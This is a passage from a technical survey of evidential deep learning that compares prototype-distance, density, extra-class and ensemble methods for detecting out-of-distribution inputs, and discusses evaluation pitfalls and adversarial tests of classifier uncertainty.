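A ceiling on evidence does not stop an unfamiliar input from reaching that ceiling. Evidence has to depend on where the training data lie if it is to be low where they are absent. A classifier can judge how familiar an input is by the distance from its features to learned prototypes, or by the density of training examples around those features. It can also compare the predictions of several networks, since training pushes them to agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

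### Distance to prototypes

Denœux's evidential neural network, which is older than EDL, bases its beliefs on how close an input lies to a set of prototypes. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, attach it to a convolutional network, so that it measures distances between feature vectors instead of raw inputs. Each prototype i provides this much support:

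s_i = a_i × exp(−(η_i × d_i)²)

Here d_i is the distance from the features to the prototype, a_i is a constant between 0 and 1, and η_i sets how quickly support falls with distance. If the prototype belongs to a single class, that class receives a belief mass of s_i, and the remaining 1 − s_i goes to "don't know". Dempster's rule then combines the prototypes by multiplying their masses, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest to sum to 1.

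Suppose classes A and B have one prototype each, one unit apart, with a = 0.95 and η = 1. Before rescaling, A gets s_A(1 − s_B), B gets s_B(1 − s_A), and "don't know" gets (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B).

| Position of the input | Support from A | Support from B | Belief in A | Belief in B | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At prototype A | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
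| 1 unit beyond A | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 units beyond A | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

The "don't know" mass plays the same role as vacuity. It stays low for the ambiguous input between the two prototypes and approaches 1 far from both.

The number of prototypes also matters, because weak support from many of them adds up. A single prototype with a support of 0.02 leaves 0.98 for "don't know", but fifty such prototypes of the same class leave only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

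Tong and colleagues use the masses to let the network output a set of classes when it cannot identify a single class. In tests on images, signals and semantic relationships, they report better accuracy and more cautious decisions. They also note that this kind of evidential layer depends heavily on the features it receives.

Hein and colleagues prove a related guarantee for radial-basis networks, whose logits are weighted sums of decaying exponentials centred on the training points. If γ is the decay rate, every softmax probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies:

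r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all probabilities are within 0.01 of 0.1 beyond a distance of 2.6. Making the weights a hundred times larger raises A to 10,000 but extends the region of confidence only to a distance of 3.4, whereas in a linear layer it would multiply the logits by a hundred everywhere.

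The guarantee applies to softmax probabilities, so an evidential version needs one adjustment. Far from the data, the logits approach 0, so exponential evidence gives a vacuity of only 0.5, as with LogitNorm. Subtracting a constant from every logit brings this vacuity closer to 1.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, keep the linear last layer of a softmax classifier and add a class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit of this class is a weighted sum of squared features:

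o_(K+1) = sum over j of v_j × f_j² + b, with every v_j above 0

As an input moves away from the data, the features and ordinary logits of a ReLU network grow at most in proportion to the distance, while the extra logit grows with the square of the distance. As long as at least one feature keeps growing, the softmax probability of the extra class approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier has a single feature f, an ordinary logit of 2f and an extra logit of 0.1f² − 5. At f = 5, the ordinary logit is 10 and the extra logit is −2.5. The extra logit becomes the larger of the two at about f = 22, and at f = 100 it is 995, compared with 200 for the ordinary logit. The feature might never reach 22 for an image with limited pixel values, so the theorem alone does not help much with photographs. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

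They tested far-away inputs by multiplying random noise by 10,000, and realistic ones using six OOD datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was:

| Method | Far-away noise | Realistic OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gaussian density of the features (DDU) | 0% | 38.0% |
| Training for even probabilities on OOD images | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with ordinary features | 20% | 5.7% |
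| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The two kinds of extra class did equally well on realistic data, so the gain there came from training an extra class on OOD images, not from squaring the features. Squaring helped on inputs far from the training data, where the ordinary extra class varied greatly between runs. Its average of 20% over five runs, with an error of 20 points, is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give.

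If such a class were added to an evidential classifier, the detector would have to use the expected probability of that class as its uncertainty score instead of vacuity. Far from the data, the extra class could receive a huge amount of evidence, which would bring vacuity near 0 even though the classifier correctly places the input outside the known classes.

### Sharing a budget of counts by density

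Density methods try to make evidence mean what the pseudo-count interpretation promised, namely the number of training examples near the input. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, do this with a network known as PostNet. An encoder maps the input to a short feature vector z, and the evidence for class k is:

e_k = N_k × p(z | k)

N_k is the number of training examples in class k, and p(z | k) is the density of that class's examples at z. PostNet learns each density with a normalising flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through invertible steps so that the resulting density is still easy to calculate.

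A density integrates to 1, so the evidence for class k integrates to N_k over the whole feature space, and the total evidence integrates to N, the size of the training set. Charpentier and colleagues call N a certainty budget. More evidence in one region leaves less for the others, so the network can learn low evidence away from the data without seeing any OOD examples. Evidence at a given point also grows with N, unlike in a network whose loss has a fixed target.

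### Why the budget is not a limit for each input

A density is an amount per unit of volume and can be arbitrarily large if the volume is small. Take a class with 5,000 training images whose features follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each of six dimensions. The density at the centre is 1/((2π)³σ⁶), so halving σ multiplies it by 64. With ten classes and no evidence for the other nine, the class produces:

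| σ | Evidence at the centre | Evidence 4 standard deviations away | Vacuity there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 20 million | 6,800 | 0.001 |

The evidence integrates to 5,000 in both rows, but with σ = 0.1, even an input four standard deviations from the centre gets more evidence than the class has training images. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge this property, noting that as the density of very likely inputs goes to infinity, the network becomes completely certain of its class probabilities.

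The budget limits how much of the feature space can have high evidence. If the total budget is 50,000, the region where evidence exceeds 1,000 units has a volume of at most 50. However, the encoder determines which inputs land in that region, and the budget does not prevent it from mapping unfamiliar images there.

The training loss also favours narrow clusters. PostNet uses the digamma loss with an entropy term of weight 0.00001. This is equivalent to a full KL penalty and gives a target of 100,000 units per training image. That is twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10, so the encoder can lower the loss by packing each class more tightly. Charpentier and colleagues apply batch normalisation after the encoder to stabilise training, but this fixes only the overall spread of the features, not the width of each cluster.

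Their Natural Posterior Network (2021) replaces the separate class densities with a single one. The evidence for a class is a fixed budget times the density at z times the predicted probability of that class. The design also extends to outputs other than classes, such as counts and real numbers. Like the separate densities, the single density has no upper limit.

### Using density only to reduce evidence

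Density-aware EDL (DAEDL) avoids the problem of density peaks by letting density reduce the network's output but never increase it. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) motivates the method with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. A standard evidential classifier was uncertain mainly along the boundary between the classes and confident about OOD points far from both.

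DAEDL trains the network with the 2018 loss but sets alpha_k = exp(o_k), without the added 1. After training, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features. For a new input, it computes the log density L and rescales it using the lowest and highest values found among the training images:

s = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min), clipped to between 0 and 1

alpha_k = exp(s × o_k)

For a ten-class network with a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the others, the result is:

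| s | Dirichlet strength | K/S | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,990 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Any input with a lower density than every training image gets s = 0 and therefore a flat Dirichlet, however large its logits are. Yoon and Kim prove that predictions become uniform in this way as an input's distance from the training data goes to infinity, under assumptions that tie distance in feature space to distance in input space.

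The lower end of the scale depends on a single training image, which makes it fragile. If the log densities of the training images run from −100 to 0, an OOD image with a log density of −150 has an s of 0. Adding one mislabelled or corrupted image at −500 to the training set raises the OOD image's s to 0.7 and lowers its K/S in the example from 1 to 0.04. Using a low percentile of the training densities instead of the minimum would avoid this, but it would also flatten the output for a few genuine training images.

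Yoon and Kim trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. DAEDL reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for standard EDL. With Dirichlet strength as the score, DAEDL's AUPR was 85.5% on house numbers and 88.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.1% and 84.2% for standard EDL and 77.7% and 82.1% for PostNet.

Most of that improvement did not depend on the density. Yoon and Kim also applied spectral normalisation, as they later did in F-EDL. With the exponential in place, the AUPR for each combination was:

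| Spectral normalisation | Density | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| No | Yes | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Yes | No | 84.6% | 87.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Density added about four points on its own, but at most one when combined with spectral normalisation. On house numbers, this smaller gain is less than the 1.4-point standard deviation between runs. Anyone who already uses spectral normalisation may therefore want to check whether the density step is worth adding.

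### Evidence as sample size times density times class probability

DIP-EDL, the method of Carlotti and colleagues, goes back to counting. They reason that a small neighbourhood of an input x should contain a number of training examples proportional to n × p(x), where n is the size of the training set. A share p(k | x) of those examples should belong to class k. The evidence is therefore:

e_k = n × p(x) × p(k | x)

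By Bayes' rule, this equals PostNet's formula when both use the same space and exact densities. Unlike PostNet, DIP-EDL needs one overall density instead of one per class, and it trains the classifier and the density model separately. The classifier can be any model that outputs probabilities, including a random forest.

Suppose the number of training examples, n, is 50,000, the density is 0.002 and the classifier gives two of ten classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The two classes get 90 and 10 units of evidence, and vacuity is 0.09. With twice as many training examples, they get 180 and 20 units, and vacuity falls to 0.05. With the original 50,000 examples but a density of 0.000001, total evidence is 0.05 and vacuity is 0.995, even though the classifier still gives the first class a probability of 0.9.

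Real densities are harder to use. In high-dimensional spaces, log densities can be below −1,000, and exponentiating them gives zero on a computer. Carlotti and colleagues therefore standardise the log density by subtracting the average over the training images and dividing by the standard deviation. This raises the density to a power as well as rescaling it, so the evidence is no longer an estimate of how many examples lie nearby. An average training image gets about n units. With the 40,000 training images used for CIFAR-10, the formula gives:

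| Log density, in standard deviations from the training average | Evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 0.0002 |
| −2 | 5,400 | 0.002 |
| −5 | 270 | 0.04 |
| −10 | 1.8 | 0.85 |

An image whose density is five standard deviations below average is very unusual, but a cut-off of 0.5 would still accept it. So the ranking can be very good even when the amounts of evidence are far too high.

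The results on CIFAR-10 show this pattern. The last column gives the Brier score on house numbers, measured here as the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and an even split. It ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.9 for complete certainty in one class.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Brier score, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | 75.4% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 0.05 |
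| PostNet | 81.7% | 77.6% | 76.9% | 0.47 |
| DAEDL | 88.8% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 0.38 |
| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 0.63 |
| Dropout | 95.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.1% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.42 |
| DIP-EDL | 95.0% | 96.6% | 90.0% | 0.11 |

PostNet, DAEDL and Re-EDL used the networks from their own papers, while the other methods used WideResNet-28-10, so part of DIP-EDL's lead over those three may come from a stronger network. Standard EDL's accuracy varied by 15 points between runs, which suggests that some runs failed. Dropout and the ensemble are better comparisons, and DIP-EDL, which uses a single network, clearly beat dropout on house numbers and roughly matched the ensemble.

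The ranking comes from the density. Removing it lowered AUROC to about 50% on both OOD datasets, while removing the classifier did not change AUROC. The detector is thus a Gaussian density model of the features, and the Dirichlet only converts its score into evidence.

Multiplying all the evidence by a constant between 0.1 and 10 left AUROC unchanged but moved the Brier score on house numbers from 0.06 to 0.20. Anyone using a fixed cut-off has to choose this constant on validation data, just as they would choose the weight of a KL penalty.

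The ranking is robust to an imprecise density estimate. When Carlotti and colleagues added random noise to the standardised log density, AUROC on house numbers fell from 96.3% to 95.1% at a noise level of two standard deviations and to 90.0% at five.

### Where density models go wrong

Density estimation becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. The CIFAR-10 network in the DIP-EDL experiments has 640 features, so the covariance matrix of each class has about 205,000 distinct entries, which the method must estimate from about 4,000 images. If a class has fewer images than there are features, its covariance matrix cannot be inverted. Sharing one matrix between all classes avoids this but assumes that the features have the same covariance in every class.

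An input can also have high density without resembling any real training example. In an idealised Gaussian with 640 independent features, a typical training image lies about 25 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in many features add up. Almost no training image lies near the mean itself, yet the log density there is 320 higher than at a typical image. On DIP-EDL's standardised scale, the log density at the mean is about 18 standard deviations above average, so an unfamiliar image whose features all took average values would receive more than a trillion units of evidence. DAEDL avoids this extreme because it caps s at 1.

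Charpentier and colleagues cite studies in which generative models trained on all the input features failed to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They instead estimate density in a small feature space that keeps only class-relevant information. Carlotti and colleagues got an AUROC above 99.9% when they used pixel densities to distinguish MNIST digits from Japanese characters, but for CIFAR-10 they too used features.

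Rashid and colleagues got mixed results with a Gaussian density model (DDU). It detected all far-away noise, and on realistic data it had a lower FPR95 than softmax for four of the five training datasets. On the fifth, MNIST, its FPR95 was 47.7%, compared with 10.9% for softmax. Adding an extra class worked better than DDU on realistic data in every case, but that method had the advantage of training on OOD images.

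DIP-EDL can also perform poorly when the feature space is small. Carlotti and colleagues trained a network to tell galaxies from quasars by their spectra and used stars as OOD inputs. With 32 features, DIP-EDL's AUROC was 67.9%, below the ensemble's 74.3%. They attribute the weak results to the small training set and to spectral features that stars share with the other two classes.

### When unfamiliar inputs land on familiar features

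Distance and density methods can only use differences that the features preserve. A network can separate trucks from frogs by detecting only wheels. A tractor then gets the same features as a truck, so its distance to the truck prototype is zero and its density is as high as a real truck's. This loss of distinguishing information is called feature collapse, and no adjustment to the distance or density formula can undo it.

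*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Its detector combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Removing CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class, raised average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%. AUROC rose from 91.6% to 93.7% on house numbers and from 89.6% to 90.8% on a subset of CIFAR-100.

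The comparison used one training run of each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so a difference of 1.2 points could be due to chance. The paper suggests that tight clusters squeeze the space between classes or distort the covariance matrix, but it did not test either explanation or measure whether OOD images land on training features. The network was also an ordinary classifier, so the result gives a reason to monitor cluster width in an evidential one but does not prove what causes its errors.

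One remedy is to keep features from earlier layers, which discard less information. In the same study, using only the last block lowered average AUROC from 93.7% to 92.7%, again in a single run. Another remedy is spectral normalisation, which DAEDL uses. Alone, it limits how far apart a layer can push two inputs but does not stop the layer from merging them. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, help keep different inputs apart. Yoon and Kim's guarantee about distance in the input space therefore requires residual blocks, which the VGG-16 in their CIFAR-10 experiments does not have.

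### Evidence from disagreement between models

Networks trained separately may discard different details, so they can disagree about an unfamiliar input even when each one is confident. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* turns this disagreement into a Dirichlet distribution. It trains several ordinary softmax networks, collects their probabilities for an input, and finds the Dirichlet whose means and variances match those of the probabilities. Maximum likelihood estimation can then refine the fit.

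The variance of a class probability under a Dirichlet is m(1 − m)/(S + 1), where m is its mean. Solving for the Dirichlet strength gives:

S = m(1 − m)/variance − 1

With more than two classes, each class gives its own value of S, and the method has to reconcile them. With two classes, five networks might give class A these probabilities:

| Probabilities of class A | Mean | Variance | S | K/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
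| 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 449 | 0.004 |
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 1,249 | 0.002 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.66, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.064 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | Undefined |

In the second row, the input is ambiguous but the networks agree, so vacuity is low. Vacuity is high in the third row because the networks disagree. In the last row, S falls below K, which would mean negative evidence under alpha_k = e_k + 1. A practical version therefore has to set a minimum.

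The formula sets no maximum on the evidence. If the networks agree exactly, the variance is zero and the evidence is infinite, even if they are wrong. This can happen far from the training data, where ReLU networks give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If five networks chose between two classes independently and at random, all five would agree one time in sixteen. Networks that share their training data and architecture are not independent and are likely to agree more often. Disagreement therefore lowers the evidence on many unfamiliar inputs, but it does not guarantee low evidence on any particular one.

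The paper's own experiments cover calibration and selective classification, in which the classifier declines to answer when it is too uncertain. It reports results as good as or better than those of evidential networks, but does not test OOD detection. In the DIP-EDL comparison, the ensemble had the highest AUROC for OOD detection on CIFAR-100 and on the star spectra, where unfamiliar inputs most resemble familiar ones.

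The main disadvantage of using five networks is that they need five training runs and five passes per prediction, which gives up the speed that makes evidential classifiers attractive. Density methods need one training run and one pass per prediction, plus a fitted density model. With 640 features and a separate covariance matrix per class, that model stores about 4 million numbers for ten classes and 410 million for a thousand.

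Shen and colleagues use bootstrap distillation to return to a single forward pass. They train several networks on random resamples of the training set, drawn with replacement, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. They found that including model uncertainty this way made the uncertainty estimates more faithful and improved performance on practical tasks, though training took more computation. However, if the final network is trained only on familiar images, on which the original networks mostly agree, its training includes few examples of the disagreement that should lower its evidence on unfamiliar inputs.

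## Testing whether a remedy works

A remedy can lower a classifier's evidence without making the classifier any better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The simplest example is to divide every input's evidence by 100 after training. For four inputs to a ten-class network, this has the following effect:

| Input | Evidence before | Vacuity before | Evidence after | Vacuity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
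| Familiar image 1 | 190 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| Familiar image 2 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| OOD image 1 | 140 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| OOD image 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The order of the inputs stays the same, so AUROC and FPR95 don't change. AUROC is still 75% because the OOD image has the higher vacuity in three of the four pairs of one familiar and one OOD image. FPR95 is still 50% because a threshold that accepts both familiar images also accepts one of the two OOD images. But a fixed cut-off of 0.3, which used to accept both familiar images and one OOD image, now rejects all four.

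AUROC and FPR95 therefore cannot show whether a smaller scale of evidence helped. Lower confidence does not show better detection either. Average vacuity rose from 0.28 to 0.93 on the OOD images, but it rose even more on the familiar images, from 0.08 to 0.88.

The invariance holds for vacuity but not for entropy, because the 1 in alpha_k = e_k + 1 does not shrink with the evidence. Suppose one input has 100 units of evidence for a single class and another has 1,000 units for each of two classes. Their entropies are 0.46 and 0.72, so the second input looks more uncertain. Dividing all the evidence by 100 changes the entropies to 2.27 and 1.64, so the first input now looks more uncertain. An AUROC based on entropy can therefore change when only the scale of the evidence changes.

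### Giving the old classifier the new scale

Researchers can find out how much of an improvement comes from scale by comparing the new classifier with a rescaled version of the old one on OOD images. The rescaling multiplies the old classifier's evidence by one constant, chosen so that both classifiers have the same median vacuity on familiar validation images.

Suppose the old classifier typically assigns 990 units of evidence to familiar images and 190 to OOD images, while the new one assigns 90 and 10. With ten classes, typical OOD vacuity rises from 0.05 to 0.50. Dividing the old classifier's evidence by 11 also gives familiar images 90 units, and it gives OOD images about 17, for a vacuity of 0.37. This rescaling produces most of the rise without any retraining, so only the increase from 0.37 to 0.50 requires the remedy.

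If the old classifier does just as well after rescaling by a constant, rescaling is the simpler remedy. Reducing evidence can also conflict with improving AUROC. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues got better AUROCs from penalties that allowed more evidence.

### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | Measure | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking inputs for human review | AUROC, and the share of OOD inputs among those reviewed | Number of inputs people can review |
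| Refusing a set share of familiar inputs | FPR95 | 95% of ID inputs accepted |
| Refusing above a set vacuity | Shares of ID and OOD inputs accepted | The cut-off, chosen before the final test |
| Avoiding wrong answers | Accuracy on accepted inputs as the share refused rises | Shares refused |

A reviewer's workload depends on how rare OOD inputs are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 80 OOD inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about 14% of the flagged inputs are OOD.

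### When the test sets have different numbers of classes

The vacuities of ID and OOD inputs are comparable only if K is the same for both. McNamara found such a mismatch in the IB-EDL code and measured its effect on a language model trained on four-option science questions.

Suppose a familiar question has a Dirichlet strength of 18 and an unfamiliar one has 20. Their vacuities are 4/18 = 0.22 and 4/20 = 0.20, so the detector ranks them wrongly. If the evaluation code counts five options instead of four for the unfamiliar question, its vacuity becomes 5/20 = 0.25 and the ranking looks correct. This miscount raises the vacuity of every unfamiliar question by 25%. A question with no evidence gets a vacuity of 1.25, which is above the maximum of 1.

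The bonus matters most when the two groups overlap heavily, because a small shift then reorders many pairs. On easy science questions, it raised standard EDL's AUROC from 49.4% to 84.0%, and IB-EDL's by 42.7 percentage points. The bonus also hid the difference between easy and hard tests. With five options, IB-EDL scored 97% on the science questions and 94% on mathematics, but with four it scored 55% and 72%.

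McNamara also added empty options to harder science questions, counting them in both K and S:

| Options, familiar questions | Options, unfamiliar questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 85.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 92.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 58.1% |

Adding one empty option to every question turns a vacuity of u into 5u/(4 + u). The new value rises with u, so the ranking of questions by vacuity and the AUROC stay the same.

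This error is easy to copy from existing code. McNamara traced the five-option setting to an earlier codebase and also found it in later projects, although 7,750 of the 7,787 questions in the two science sets have four options. Dividing entropy by its maximum for each number of options, K, does not reliably correct this. In the original code, the fifth option also received real evidence from the model, and the mismatch still inflated the AUROC of normalised entropy by up to 0.311.

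An image classifier avoids this error because it has the same output classes for every image. For question answering, it is safest to report K for both sets and compare vacuities only where K is the same. If the unfamiliar questions have five options, removing one changes the test, so the result needs a note saying so.

### Comparing the evidence with retrained networks

A good ranking does not show that the amount of evidence is right. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* proposes a direct test, which compares an evidential classifier's Dirichlet with a reference distribution. The reference is the distribution of predictions that ordinary networks would give for the same input if each were trained on a new training set of the same size. The spread of the Dirichlet should match the spread of these predictions.

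The main experiment used an artificial two-class problem in which the true probability of one class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. Each input was a single number, between 0 and 0.5 in training and between 0 and 1 in testing. The researchers drew 100 training sets, trained a small network on each, and compared the spread of the predictions with the output of evidential networks of the same design. They repeated this for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

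With the digamma loss and no penalty, the evidential network's spread was almost zero, consistent with the paper's theorem on Dirac distributions. An entropy penalty widened the spread, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 did not clearly reduce this difference. With a loss computed from the average probabilities, such as the marginal-likelihood loss, 40 runs on the same training set gave widely varying parameters unless the researchers added a penalty.

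The paper describes the penalty as an "uncertainty budget". The penalty weight sets the total uncertainty over the training points, regardless of the reference distribution. The accompanying theorem proves only that some penalty weight and some input give a mismatch. The experiments suggest that the mismatch is common, but they cover only small artificial problems. The reference distribution also depends on the architecture and optimiser, so it is not the only correct measure of uncertainty.

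Vacuity can rank inputs without measuring the classifier's epistemic uncertainty about each one. Suppose retrained networks give class A an average probability of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two-class Dirichlet with the same mean and standard deviation has a strength of 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20 and a vacuity of 0.10. An evidential classifier that gives the same average with a strength of 200 has a standard deviation of only 0.03 and a vacuity of 0.01.

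Outside a simulation, one can resample the existing training set with replacement instead of drawing new ones. With ten networks, the estimated variance has a typical error of almost 50%, compared with about 14% with a hundred. Ten networks are therefore enough to detect evidence that is ten times too large, but not 20% too large.

### What each kind of test input reveals

| Test inputs | What they can reveal | How they can mislead |
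|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Unfamiliar objects with almost the same features as a known class | Some images may belong to a known class |
| Far-OOD | Oversized features and other gross failures | Good results may not extend to similar objects |
| Noise of rising strength | Whether vacuity rises as inputs move away from the training data | The original label may still be correct |
| Scaled inputs | Whether evidence grows far from the data | Clipping pixel values limits the test |
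| Scaled features | Whether the last layer turns size into evidence | A cosine layer passes by design |
| Inputs optimised to raise evidence | How much evidence an unfamiliar input can get | A failed search looks like robustness |

*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) reports that standard EDL accepted a larger share of near-OOD images than far-OOD ones. When trained on MNIST digits, it accepted 10.7% of images from EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, and 2.5% of clothing images. When trained on CIFAR-10, it accepted 17.2% of CIFAR-100 images and 10.9% of house numbers. The paper defines near-OOD sets as sharing some classes with the training data. If images of those classes stay in the test set, accepting them is correct but counts as an error.

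If no suitable OOD set exists, a class left out of training can serve as one. Kopetzki and colleagues did this with two tabular datasets.

Plotting accuracy and vacuity against noise strength shows which changes first. If vacuity rises long before accuracy falls, the classifier will reject images it could have classified. If accuracy falls first, the classifier will make confident mistakes at noise levels where vacuity has not yet risen. Yoon and Kim similarly used a series of progressively generated OOD sets to test whether DAEDL's uncertainty followed distance from the training data.

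One scaling test can multiply raw inputs by 2, 10 and 100 if they have no natural limits, and a second can multiply the features by 0.5, 2 and 4. Unlike rescaling all features to a common norm, the second test preserves the relative differences in feature norm between inputs. With a cosine layer, scaling the features should change the evidence only by rounding error, so any larger change indicates a mistake in the code.

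### Searching for inputs with high evidence

An ordinary adversarial attack tries to change the predicted class and may not change the evidence, so a test of evidence has to target it directly. The test starts from an OOD image and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the logarithm of S. If a step goes beyond the allowed distance from the original image, the test moves the image back within that distance. It repeats this process from several random starting points and keeps the highest evidence found.

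The attack on OOD images by Kopetzki and colleagues was a similar search, with the spread of the Dirichlet (its differential entropy) as the target. For house-number images and networks trained on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve was:

| Network | Unaltered | Distance 0.5 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | 80.3% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| PostNet | 81.8% | 23.3% | 18.1% |
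| Prior Network | 54.4% | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| Network distilled from an ensemble | 82.8% | 20.8% | 15.4% |

This measure depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. The results are consistent with using the full test sets, which contain 10,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 unfamiliar house-number images, and treating familiar images as the positive class. If so, guessing would score 28% and a completely reversed ranking would score 15.4%, as two of the networks did. Altering the familiar images to look unfamiliar worsened the results to a similar degree.

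Every change allowed at a small distance is also allowed at a larger one, so detection should never improve as the distance grows. On sensor readings from electric motors, PostNet's score fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at a distance of 0.5 but rose to 99.4% at 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density model explains its better scores at large distances. But the changes that lowered its score at 0.5 were still allowed at 4, so misleading inputs still existed and the search must have missed them, perhaps because the density model makes them harder to find.

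A cosine layer can also block a gradient-based search for misleading images. Its gradient can almost vanish at low cosines, as it can at the start of training, and the search then stops at once even if a misleading image is nearby. Maximising the largest cosine instead of the evidence avoids this.

The training loss also affects the outcome. Pandey and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 that without a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, vacuity stayed low as the attack grew stronger. They also found that adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training set, was sensitive to the strength of this penalty and could become ineffective.

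### Why resistance to attacks can mislead

Adversarial training can make a classifier more accurate but leave more of its mistakes undetected. Suppose a network would get 50 of 100 altered images wrong but refuses to classify 40 of those, leaving 10 undetected mistakes. After adversarial training, it would get 40 wrong but refuses only 15 of those, leaving 25. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found this pattern in several established training methods, which improved accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of predictions by uncertainty.

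One method trains on images altered to change the Dirichlet parameters as much as possible, and penalises that change. The paper introducing it proves that if no parameter changes by more than some factor, neither does their sum, S. If every parameter stays within a factor of two, a vacuity of 0.2 stays between 0.1 and 0.4. It is therefore useful for a test to include the largest change in log parameters, although a search can only find a lower bound on the worst case. The paper's detection experiments use entropy to decide which predictions to reject, so they do not test vacuity.

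Better resistance on familiar inputs can also come with worse resistance on unfamiliar ones. Kopetzki and colleagues certified decisions with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and calculates a distance within which the decision cannot change. After one form of adversarial training, the 2018 method's decisions were both correct and certified for 29% of familiar images and 97% of unfamiliar ones at one noise level. At twice the noise, the figures were 84% and 8%. Reporting only one group would therefore be misleading at either noise level.

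A defence by Barker and colleagues, conflict-aware EDL (C-EDL), illustrates both this problem and the problem of scale. It makes several slightly transformed copies of an image, averages their Dirichlet parameters and shrinks the result when the copies disagree or support competing classes. It works on an already trained network. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the averages over ten runs were:

| Share accepted | Standard EDL | Averaging the copies only | C-EDL |
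|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 67.3% | 60.5% | 54.7% |
| Unaltered OOD images | 10.9% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| OOD images after an attack | 20.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

In the published version, *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) report that C-EDL reduces acceptance of OOD data by up to about 55% and of attacked data by up to about 90%. But C-EDL also accepted almost 13 percentage points fewer familiar images here. A stricter cut-off for standard EDL would also reduce OOD acceptance, so a fair comparison has to set both methods to accept the same share of familiar images. Averaging the copies accounts for most of the reduction for attacked data.

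C-EDL accepted 4.7% of unaltered OOD images but only 1.3% of attacked ones, so the last row of the table is not a worst case either. An attacker would do better to leave the images alone. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, even standard EDL accepted fewer images after the attack (14.0%) than before it (17.2%). An attack meant to raise evidence should get at least as many images accepted as when they are unaltered. Against C-EDL, it should also calculate its gradients through all the transformed copies.

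### Controls for a fair comparison

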